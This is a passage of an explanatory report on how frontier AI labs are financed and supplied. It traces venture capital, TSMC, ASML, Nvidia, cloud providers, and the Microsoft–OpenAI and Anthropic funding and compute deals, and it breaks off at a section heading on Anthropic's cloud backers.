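# Venture capital, cloud providers and the chip supply chain: how frontier AI development is funded and supplied

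## What a frontier AI lab needs and who supplies it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Besides researchers and data, a lab needs compute, the computing capacity to train its models and run them for users. It also needs money to pay for much of that compute before customers pay for the results. Investors supply the money. Cloud companies supply data centres full of specialised chips, which come from a chain of chipmakers in only a few countries. Since 2019, these three groups have become tied together through shareholdings, long computing contracts, loans and guarantees.

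### From a share to a chip

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the general public in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO) priced at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds from the sale at about $91.6 billion before fees.

Much of that money will go on compute, which Anthropic mostly rents, partly from Google. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes this sum whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as Google provides it. If the investor's $83 goes towards that contract, Google puts part of it towards a data centre and the chips inside, including the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that it develops with Broadcom, a US chip company. Neither Google nor Broadcom has a factory that can make such chips. They order them from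 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan, so a few of the investor's dollars end up there.

Suppliers also invest in Anthropic. Alongside the IPO, it sold another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC subsidiary. Google, Broadcom and TSMC, the three companies in the chain just described, therefore own part of the customer whose money reaches them.

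### Investors

Equity is ownership of part of a company. An investor who buys newly issued shares gives the company money with no promise of repayment, only the chance to sell the shares for more later or receive part of future profits. A company that takes on debt must repay the lender with interest on fixed dates, however the business is doing. A young lab with heavy costs and uncertain sales can't easily promise that, so equity suits it better. The traditional source of equity funding is venture capital, money that funds invest in young private companies in the expectation that a few large successes will pay for many failures.

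A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. According to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), Anthropic's valuation was $1.5 trillion at that price, which implies roughly 18 billion shares. Anthropic received money only for the new shares it sold, about 8% of the total.

Six months earlier, while still a private company, Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a round led by the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, partly to expand its compute. The round valued the company at $965 billion including the new cash (a "post-money" valuation), so the $65 billion bought a little under 7% of it. Quartz (2026) reported that $15 billion of the round came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon, which means that nearly a quarter of the money came from firms that sell compute.

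Suppliers that buy shares in a lab do not necessarily get a say in how it is run. The seven companies that bought shares alongside Anthropic's IPO hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before an IPO, describes holders of Class N stock as primarily "strategic business partners".

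### Cloud companies

Labs use compute for training and inference. Training is the long calculation that produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a developer pays for training before it knows what the model is worth, then keeps paying to retrain, test and update it. Inference costs grow with use, as does income, but the costs can also grow faster than the number of users. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, estimates that an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps on its own, uses 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using the same model.

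Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

Hyperscalers and neoclouds rent out this capacity. Hyperscalers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run cloud data centres on the largest scale. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, are newer and smaller and mainly rent out AI chips. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects the neoclouds it works with to have 8 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year before.

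Both kinds of cloud company give a lab the use of machines and take on the capital expenditure (capex), the spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The lab pays them over a period of years and, in larger contracts, makes a compute commitment, a promise to pay for capacity over a long period, often regardless of use. A neocloud can show this commitment to a bank when it wants to borrow. In a sponsored article published by The Information, Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets would always finance construction for customers with good credit. Robbins has an interest in lenders believing this, but it explains why a neocloud values a contract with such a customer for more than the rent.

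In the passages of its prospectus that Forlini quotes, Anthropic warned that the hyperscalers that supply it (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn from its orders how its business works. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models.

### Chipmakers

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips, and Anthropic trains and runs Claude on all three. Most firms that design accelerators have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC is the leading foundry. Other firms supply the foundry's machines and the memory that sits beside the processor.

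Suppliers earn very uneven amounts from AI data centres. Techflie (2025), a blog that relayed analysts' figures in October 2025, cited an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that GPUs account for about 39% of all spending on an AI data centre. Since Nvidia then kept about 70% of its sales as gross profit, Bernstein calculated that nearly 30% of the total became Nvidia's gross profit. The bank TD Cowen put TSMC's income at $1.3 billion for each gigawatt of capacity. Bernstein estimated the full cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, which puts the GPUs at almost $14 billion. TSMC, which manufactures the GPUs, thus earns about a tenth of what they sell for. This comparison is approximate because it combines figures from two sets of analysts, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.

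### What a gigawatt costs

The industry describes a large data centre by its electrical power, because power limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt (GW) would serve around a million US homes. Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, the figure most often repeated in the industry. His company, Nvidia, sells the most expensive part of that capacity, so his estimate should be checked against others.

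*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives Bernstein's lower estimate and breaks down the cost of a single rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, into $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, published a second independent estimate in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The newest figure comes from a supplier, the server maker Foxconn. Its chairman, Young Liu, expects a site with Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, to hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The splits for Bernstein and Foxconn below follow from these rack figures.

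| Estimate | Total per GW | Computing hardware | Buildings, power, cooling and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* | $35 billion | about $20 billion | about $15 billion |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | $30 billion | $14 billion |
| Foxconn, in Wccftech | up to $47 billion | about $32 billion | about $15 billion |

The three estimates give similar costs for everything except the hardware. They suggest a working split of Huang's $50 billion into roughly $35 billion for chips and other computing equipment and $15 billion for the site.

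The estimates differ partly because they measure gigawatts differently. Epoch AI's $44 billion figure is per gigawatt of power for the servers alone. Its typical figure per gigawatt for the whole facility, including cooling and other overheads, is closer to $30 billion. It is not always clear which measure is used in announcements of new data centres.

The other part is the chip generation. Nvidia said on its August 2026 earnings call that it could sell about $18 billion of equipment per gigawatt for its Hopper generation, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, SiliconANGLE reported. Bernstein priced Grace Blackwell racks, so its estimate is already a generation old. The $40 billion figure assumes that a customer buys everything Nvidia offers, including processors and networking. A $50 billion budget would then leave $10 billion for land, buildings and power, which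 is less than any of the estimates above allows. The budget may therefore be too low for the newest equipment, though no independent estimate for Vera Rubin has yet settled the question.

Costs also continue after construction, and chips lose their value much sooner than buildings do. Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of owning and running a US site with one gigawatt of Grace Blackwell computing equipment. To recover the purchase price and earn a normal return, the owner must set aside 24 cents a year for every dollar spent on servers and networking, compared with 13 cents for every dollar spent on the facility. With electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. It would fall to $7 billion if the chips stayed useful for seven years and rise to $13 billion if they lasted only three.

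Labs rent because building is so expensive. At $50 billion per gigawatt, all the money Anthropic raised from the public and its suppliers in November 2026 would pay for a little over two gigawatts. Its arrangement for Google TPUs, supplied through Broadcom from 2027, alone covers about 3.5 gigawatts, according to the investment firm InterCapital. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the company's total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

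### Who owns which stage

Vertical integration means that one firm owns successive stages of production, as when a steelmaker owns its iron mines. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of calling a company upstream of those it supplies and downstream of those that supply it. The researchers collected over 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, many of which held several positions at once. They prefer the term "network" because "chain" suggests a single direction. Upstream and downstream lose their meaning where the links form a loop, as when a chipmaker owns shares in a lab that rents its chips.

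Marciniak lists several advantages of integration for a lab. A company that owns a cloud platform and a profitable business around it can reserve scarce processors for its own models, spread fixed costs over many services, and put the models into software that people already use. Its rivals may have to rent from it. Marciniak notes that forces such as cheaper inference and freely downloadable models work against these advantages, but does not think they remove the dependence on advanced chips and very large clouds.

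The chip supply chain is mostly divided among separate firms in several countries: Nvidia designs accelerators in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines in the Netherlands, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. Cen and colleagues attribute such chains to the efficiency firms gain by specialising, and add that specialisation leaves every firm vulnerable to problems at the others.

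This limits how much a lab gains by spreading its orders across suppliers. Anthropic uses several clouds and chip designs, which gives it some protection if one cloud company raises prices or runs short. But the personal site Penchan traces Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips back to TSMC, which makes almost all of them. Fortune (2025) also named Intel and Marvell among the companies that have made silicon for Amazon's data centres. Even so, a long stoppage at TSMC would affect every cloud that Anthropic rents from.

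Google comes closest to combining chip design, cloud and a frontier lab in one company. It develops the TPU, runs the data centres that house it and owns Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models, but it relies on Broadcom for part of the chip work and on TSMC for manufacturing. Amazon and Microsoft also design their own chips and run large clouds, but the labs they are best known for backing, Anthropic and OpenAI, are separate companies.

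Ownership also determines where a lab gets its money. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group draw on the profits of a parent company and do not have to persuade outsiders to fund each new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent and must raise money from investors, lenders and, increasingly, their own suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still had $131 billion of it, so a lab that relies on outside funding is not necessarily short of cash. A parent's profits are also limited. In an analysis on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, Isabel Juniewicz found in June 2026 that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, the group as a whole would have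 to draw on savings or raise outside money to keep building at the same pace.

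## Before 2019: how venture capital, contract chipmaking and cloud computing grew up

Venture capital, contract chipmaking and cloud computing all grew up serving customers other than AI labs. Venture funds backed makers of transistors and computers. TSMC made chips for small design firms, and the big cloud providers came out of online shopping, web search and office software businesses. Private firms made most of the commercial decisions, but public money or changes in government rules mattered at several points.

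### Venture capital finds its form

American Research and Development Corporation (ARD) was the first US venture capital firm to raise money from beyond a single rich family. MIT president Karl Compton, Harvard professor Georges Doriot and other Boston figures founded it in 1946. According to *Organizing venture capital* (Hsu and Kenney, 2005), the region's textile industry was dying, and the founders hoped that companies built on laboratory research would replace it.

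In 1957 ARD invested $70,000 in Digital Equipment Corporation, a new computer maker, and by 1971 the stake had gained $355 million. ARD invested in more than a hundred companies, but it outperformed the Dow Jones index only because of Digital. Between 1946 and 1971 ARD returned 14.7% a year, compared with 12.8% for the index. Without Digital, ARD would have returned 7.4%.

ARD's structure put it at a disadvantage. Its shares traded on the stock market and its shareholders expected dividends, so it had to draw income from young companies that needed the cash. US law also barred its staff from owning shares in the companies they backed. Charles Waite, an ARD investment officer, helped rescue one of these companies and take it public. The company's founder ended up worth $10 million, while Waite received a $2,000 bonus. Several of ARD's best people left to start their own firms.

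Venture capital in California followed the semiconductor industry. Eight engineers left William Shockley's laboratory in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor with funding from Sherman Fairchild, an East Coast industrialist. According to the Computer History Museum, their improved transistor was first used in aerospace and military systems, so defence spending supported the company early on. Arthur Rock, a young New York banker who had helped arrange the deal, moved west and co-founded the venture firm Davis & Rock in 1961. He later led the funding of Intel and Apple. Stanford Law School's *Arthur Rock's Intel Memo* treats his short 1968 plan for Intel's first financing as the model for much of what venture investors still do.

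Davis & Rock was a limited partnership, a form that venture investors borrowed from oil drilling and first used in California in the late 1950s. In such a partnership, the outside investors, or limited partners, commit money for about ten years and stay out of management. The general partners choose the companies, draw a yearly fee and keep a share of the profits, which at Davis & Rock was 20%. When they sell a holding, the proceeds go back to the investors, and the partnership pays no tax on the gain. To stay in business, the general partners must then persuade investors to back another fund. Davis & Rock turned $3 million into $100 million by the time it closed in 1970.

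### What the US government changed

The federal government first tried to increase the supply of venture capital with subsidies. From 1958 it licensed small business investment companies, which could borrow up to two dollars from the government on easy terms for each dollar of their own. Several hundred opened within four years, but many were in trouble by the mid-1960s. Gompers and Lerner (1998), in *What Drives Venture Capital Fundraising?*, attribute the programme's eventual collapse to government guarantees, which encouraged excessive risk-taking.

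A change to pension rules in 1979 cost the government much less. A 1974 law required managers of company pension funds to invest as a "prudent man" would, and many took this to exclude start-ups. The Labor Department then ruled that they could judge an investment as part of a whole portfolio, so a small allocation to venture funds was acceptable. The department announced the change on June 21, 1979, after lobbying by the venture industry, according to Financial History's *A Fatal Flaw of America’s First VC Firm*.

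Gompers and Lerner found that new commitments to venture partnerships rose from $427 million in 1978 to $5.45 billion in 1983, in 1994 dollars. Pension funds' share rose from 15% to 31% over those years and reached 50% in 1986. Pension funds therefore supplied only about a third of the increase up to 1983. Individuals, foreign investors and companies also invested far more, although the new rule did not apply to them.

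The main rival explanation is the 1978 cut in the top capital gains tax rate, from 49.5% to 28%. History of Computer Communications' *The Return of Venture Capital* credits the cut with raising commitments to nearly $1 billion that year, before the pension rule changed. Gompers and Lerner's series shows no such jump, with commitments still only $483 million in 1979. They do find that lower capital gains taxes went with more venture investment, probably because more people wanted to start companies, since the effect also appeared among investors who pay no tax. Their evidence that the pension rule raised investment is strongest for pension funds, as one would expect, but their breakdown by type of investor includes only one year before the change, 1978. The rule very likely mattered a good deal, but these figures aren't enough to separate its effect cleanly from those of the tax cut and the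 economic recovery.

### Why a fund depends on one or two companies

ARD's reliance on a single winner was normal. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied US start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all the proceeds.

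The following example uses an invented fund that backs ten companies. Investors commit $120 million. The managers take $20 million in fees over ten years and invest $10 million in each company. Four companies return nothing, two return $5 million each, two return $15 million each and one returns $40 million. These nine companies return $80 million in total, so the fund's result depends on the tenth. The managers keep 20% of any profit above the original $120 million, and the annual return assumes the money stays invested for seven years.

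| Result of the tenth company | Total proceeds | Managers' share of profit | Investors receive | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | $80 million | none | $80 million | –5.6% |
| Returns 12 times the money | $200 million | $16 million | $184 million | 6.3% |
| Returns 30 times the money | $380 million | $52 million | $328 million | 15.4% |

Even with one company that returns twelve times the money invested in it, this fund does worse than the Dow Jones did while ARD was operating. Venture investors therefore look for companies that could become enormous, and can tolerate a high chance that any one of them fails.

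Picking the winner in advance is very hard. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when first investing in them. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, close to none. Investors cope by paying in stages. In Kerr and colleagues' example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. If a test has a 10% chance of going well, and the project then has a 10% chance of success, the project is worth $890 on average, after costs, once the test has gone well. It is therefore worth paying up to $89 for the test.

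The method needs tests that cost much less than the full project. A software company can find out quickly whether people want its product, but a new kind of power plant may have to be built at full size before it can be tested. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital’s Role in Financing Innovation*, add that a ten-year fund must also be able to sell its holdings within that period. Hardware of all kinds received 42% of US venture money in the late 1980s and a much smaller share later, as funds moved towards software and services.

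The sums available still grew. In 2017 the Japanese group SoftBank raised the first $93 billion for its Vision Fund, including $45 billion from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The largest earlier venture fund was about a thirtieth that size. Private companies could now raise amounts that had once required a stock market listing.

### Taiwan builds a factory for other firms' designs

Chip factories were a poor fit for venture capital. Until the 1980s a chip company normally made the chips it designed, and the factory was its largest expense. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), Chang, who spent 25 years at the US chipmaker Texas Instruments, recalled that many designers wanted to start their own companies but could not raise the money for a factory.

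Taiwan's government had been preparing for a chip industry since the early 1970s. In 1973 it founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which licensed chipmaking technology from the US company RCA. The government committed $10 million, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*. RCA trained 37 engineers, who later filled most of the senior posts in Taiwan's chip industry, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute*. In 1980 the government opened a science park at Hsinchu, next to ITRI and two universities.

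Some Taiwanese officials and Chinese-American engineers objected to ITRI's plan for a demonstration factory that would sell chips. According to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024), they wanted the state to create good conditions for innovation and leave production and sales to others. Chang's account gives their view some support. RCA's technology was about a generation behind the best when ITRI acquired it, and twelve years later ITRI's was two and a half generations behind. He blamed RCA's second-rank position and the lack of a real commercial business at ITRI.

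Chang moved to Taiwan in 1985 to run ITRI. Within weeks a minister, K.T. Li, asked him to plan a new chip company and gave him only a few days. Chang found that Taiwan had little strength in research, design, marketing or patents, but some potential in manufacturing. A company that was only a foundry, with no chips of its own, would use that strength and avoid the weaknesses. The obvious objection was that such a company had no market. Established chipmakers would send it work only when their own factories were full or when a product was losing money, and hardly any firms designed chips without making them. Chang hoped that a foundry would lead to the creation of more of these "fabless" firms.

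Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest in TSMC. SemiWiki reports that the Dutch electronics company Philips paid $58 million for 27.5% of it, Taiwan's government supplied 48% of the starting capital and private investors provided the rest. Philips's payment implies a total of about $210 million. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, cites an early report that put TSMC's authorised capital at $193 million and the cost of its second factory at $220 million, more than the company had started with.

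TSMC opened in 1987 and lost money that year and again in 1990. Its early orders were mostly leftovers from large chipmakers, while the few fabless firms, which designed chips but had no factories, used Japanese manufacturers that they trusted more. TSMC grew quickly from 1991 as more design firms opened. Its 1997 annual report says that its charter barred it from designing or making chips under its own brand, so customers could share their designs without helping a competitor. By 2007 the fabless industry had revenue of $50 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007), a conversation between Chang and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

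The Taiwanese state paid for the research institute, the licence and nearly half of TSMC. Philips took much of the early risk, and private design firms in the United States and elsewhere created the demand. The government also did well as an investor. The National Development Fund's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) shows that the fund still owned 6.37% of TSMC, worth roughly NT$1.8 trillion at the year-end share price. The fund held shares in 69 other companies in its main portfolio, but TSMC made up about 85% of its net worth, so, as with ARD, most of the value came from one investment.

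Howell concludes in *Competing Programs* that government promotion played an important part in every country where a chip industry emerged. This does not mean that promotion usually works. Taiwan made biotechnology a priority in 1982, also on the advice of foreign experts, and the National Academies found only modest results thirty years later.

### ASML and extreme-ultraviolet light

A foundry prints circuits on silicon by shining light through a pattern, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Philips and another Dutch company, ASM International, founded the lithography firm ASML in 1984, so Philips helped start two of the companies on which advanced AI chips now depend.

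The best machines of the early 2000s used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by striking about 50,000 droplets of molten tin each second, turning them into glowing plasma.

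US government laboratories did much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In 1997 a group of chipmakers led by Intel agreed to put about $250 million into the work, and ASML joined later. ASML shipped its first prototypes to research centres in 2006, but factories did not use EUV for large-scale production until about 2018. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, which is far longer than the life of a venture fund.

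ASML's customers paid for part of the last stage of developing its machines. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML for about €3.9 billion, and promised a further €1.4 billion for research. They needed the machines and did not want ASML to carry the whole risk of developing them. The money went from customers to their supplier, the opposite direction from current deals in which chip companies buy shares in AI labs.

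### Nvidia's software

Nvidia, which started in 1993 with venture capital from Sequoia and Sutter Hill, was the kind of company Chang had hoped for, because it designed graphics chips for video games and had TSMC make them. A graphics chip performs thousands of simple calculations at once to work out the colour of many points on a screen. Scientists saw that the same hardware could speed up their own calculations, but at first they had to express them as graphics problems.

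In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers write general-purpose programs for its chips in a version of the C language. There was little obvious demand for CUDA at the time, but Nvidia supported it on ordinary gaming chips too, so sales to game players funded hardware that researchers could program at low cost.

AI became a source of demand for Nvidia's chips in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it in five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards, using CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. The network's error rate in that year's main image-recognition competition was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Other researchers adopted the same tools and built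 more software on them, which made it harder to switch to another chip. The original work on CUDA was privately funded, though it drew on a Stanford project that had government research funding.

### Data centres that other businesses paid for

Lerner and Nanda point out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, all had venture backing before they went public. They built their data centres later and paid for them mostly out of profits. Amazon had built computing systems for its shop and began renting out storage and processing power in 2006. Its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, has called it a myth that the company was selling capacity left idle after the Christmas rush. Google built its data centres for search and advertising, and Microsoft already ran large ones for email and web services when it opened its Azure cloud to paying customers in 2010.

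By 2018 Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had different ways to fund their cloud businesses. According to Amazon's annual report, its cloud brought in 11% of sales but $7.3 billion of the company's $12.4 billion operating profit, so it no longer needed support from the retail business. Alphabet spent about $25 billion on capital expenditure in 2018, when its cloud revenue was only $5.8 billion and its advertising revenue was $116 billion. Microsoft could draw on profits from Windows and Office. Governments helped mainly as customers and through local tax breaks. The Central Intelligence Agency, for example, gave Amazon a cloud contract worth about $600 million in 2013.

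Computing costs less per unit in larger data centres. In 2009 a group of computer scientists at Berkeley published a comparison by the engineer James Hamilton of a data centre with about 1,000 servers and one with about 50,000. Network capacity cost roughly a seventh as much in the larger centre, and storage a fifth to a sixth as much. One administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in the larger centre, against about 140 in the smaller one.

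A large cloud also keeps its machines busier, because its customers need them at different times. The Berkeley group reported that typical servers were in use 5% to 20% of the time. If a company's server is busy 15% of the time and a cloud keeps the same machine busy 60% of the time, the cloud's cost per useful hour is a quarter of the company's. This advantage matters less for training AI models, since a lab may run thousands of chips day and night for weeks, but the lab still gains from the cloud's buying power, access to electricity and experience of building quickly.

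### The first links to AI

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company with about 75 employees, in January 2014. DeepMind had raised venture capital from investors including Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, but had no product on sale. Google did not disclose the price, which press reports put at around £400 million. In 2018, DeepMind lost £470 million on revenue of £103 million, according to its UK accounts. Nearly all of that revenue came from other parts of Alphabet.

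Google was also starting to make its own chips for AI. In 2013 its engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition by neural networks would double the computing its data centres had to do. They designed the first TPU and had it running in those data centres within 15 months, in 2015. It could only run finished models, but the second version, which Google announced in 2017, could also train them.

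OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly out of concern that a single company might control advanced AI. Its backers, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, pledged $1 billion. OpenAI said at launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Donations fell far short of the pledge, and OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

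OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, according to its tax return. Donors could cover a bill of that size. But OpenAI's researchers calculated in 2018 that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012, and donors could expect no financial return to justify paying for such growth. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

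## 2019 to 2024: cloud companies become the labs' main backers

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to do its computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a condition that a venture fund had no reason to set. From 2023, Amazon and Google made similar deals with Anthropic, exchanging money for shares and cloud spending. By the end of 2024, the three companies had invested about $24 billion in the two labs, based on public figures in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission.

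### Training costs outgrow venture funds

In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. By comparison, The Information has described $15 million as a standard target for a manager's first venture fund. If a $3 billion fund, about the largest before SoftBank's Vision Fund, had put a tenth of its money into one lab, the resulting $300 million would have covered less than a third of a $1 billion training run.

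The way costs rose also suited venture investors poorly, because they usually pay for a cheap test first. A lab can predict some of a model's performance from smaller trial runs, but only the full run produces a model it can sell, and Amodei expected each generation to cost several times as much as the last.

Cloud companies had the money to fund the labs and already owned the computers the labs needed. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the quarter to June 2024 was $19 billion, more than it had invested in OpenAI over five years.

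### What venture investors still supplied

Anj Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, says that 21 of the 22 venture firms he introduced to the company in its early days turned it down. He gave the count in a podcast interview, 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). Podcast Digest's summary of the interview, *The Early Days of Anthropic*, specifies that it covers only his introductions, not every firm Anthropic approached. Most of the 22 firms asked what GPT-3 was, although OpenAI had released that language model in 2020 and several of Anthropic's founders had worked on it. The founders cut their fundraising target from $500 million to $100 million, which they eventually raised with the help of people who understood machine learning.

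Midha took part in these events, but he was recalling them five years later, and his account makes him look good. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, supports the general picture but does not give the number. In QOSHE's *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026), a repost of a Forbes profile, she recalls that investors in 2021 did not see AI as a "supersexy, exciting thing". Anthropic had no public product or revenue at the time. Most venture firms do seem to have hesitated, but Dario Amodei quickly raised $1.1 billion for the company, according to the same profile.

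Early investors took a risk that most others would not, and earned large returns. Yasmin Razavi's $75 million investment grew to about $3 billion, 40 times the original sum. Larger venture firms joined as the labs grew. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Sequoia among Anthropic's backers. Thrive Capital put more than $1 billion into OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024.

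That round was small compared with the labs' needs. But according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the new investors and a $4.4 billion credit line from banks made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for money.

Venture investors also supplied contacts, as Midha did with the 22 introductions, and they often help young companies recruit senior staff. Some had connections to the cloud companies. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who co-founded LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft for more than three years.

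### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI signed three agreements. The 2019 agreement made Microsoft the lab's exclusive cloud provider and gave it sole responsibility for turning the new technology into products. In 2021 Microsoft invested a further sum, about $2 billion judging by the CMA's total, and the new agreement allowed OpenAI to sell products too. In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion under a contract lasting about eight years.

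Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits up to a cap, which press reports put at $92 billion. Anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent. OpenAI had to buy a series of supercomputers from Microsoft and run all its other work on Azure. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. Each company paid the other a share of its revenue from the technology. Microsoft had few votes and no right to appoint a director.

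A cloud provider can invest in cash or in credits that work only on its own servers. Semafor reported in November 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment was cloud computing rather than cash. Microsoft also paid in stages, and by the end of 2025 it had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, according to a summary of Microsoft's accounts by Game Industry Library (2026).

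OpenAI's demand for compute grew so fast that it and Microsoft loosened their exclusivity agreement in January 2025. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new capacity before going elsewhere. OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, had to stay on Azure. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity for research and training, which allowed for Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

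Quartz relayed a Financial Times report that Microsoft had considered suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud agreement, which some at Microsoft thought broke its remaining exclusive rights. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract in April 2026. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2026), OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total. heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* adds that the companies removed a clause tied to AGI, so the contract no longer depends on a decision about whether OpenAI has achieved it.

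OpenAI is now one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from it in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). That is nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to invest in OpenAI since 2019. But Microsoft does not disclose its profit margin on this business, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year.

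In the next three months, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, about 11% of its total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. OpenAI has promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI.

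### Anthropic takes money from two clouds

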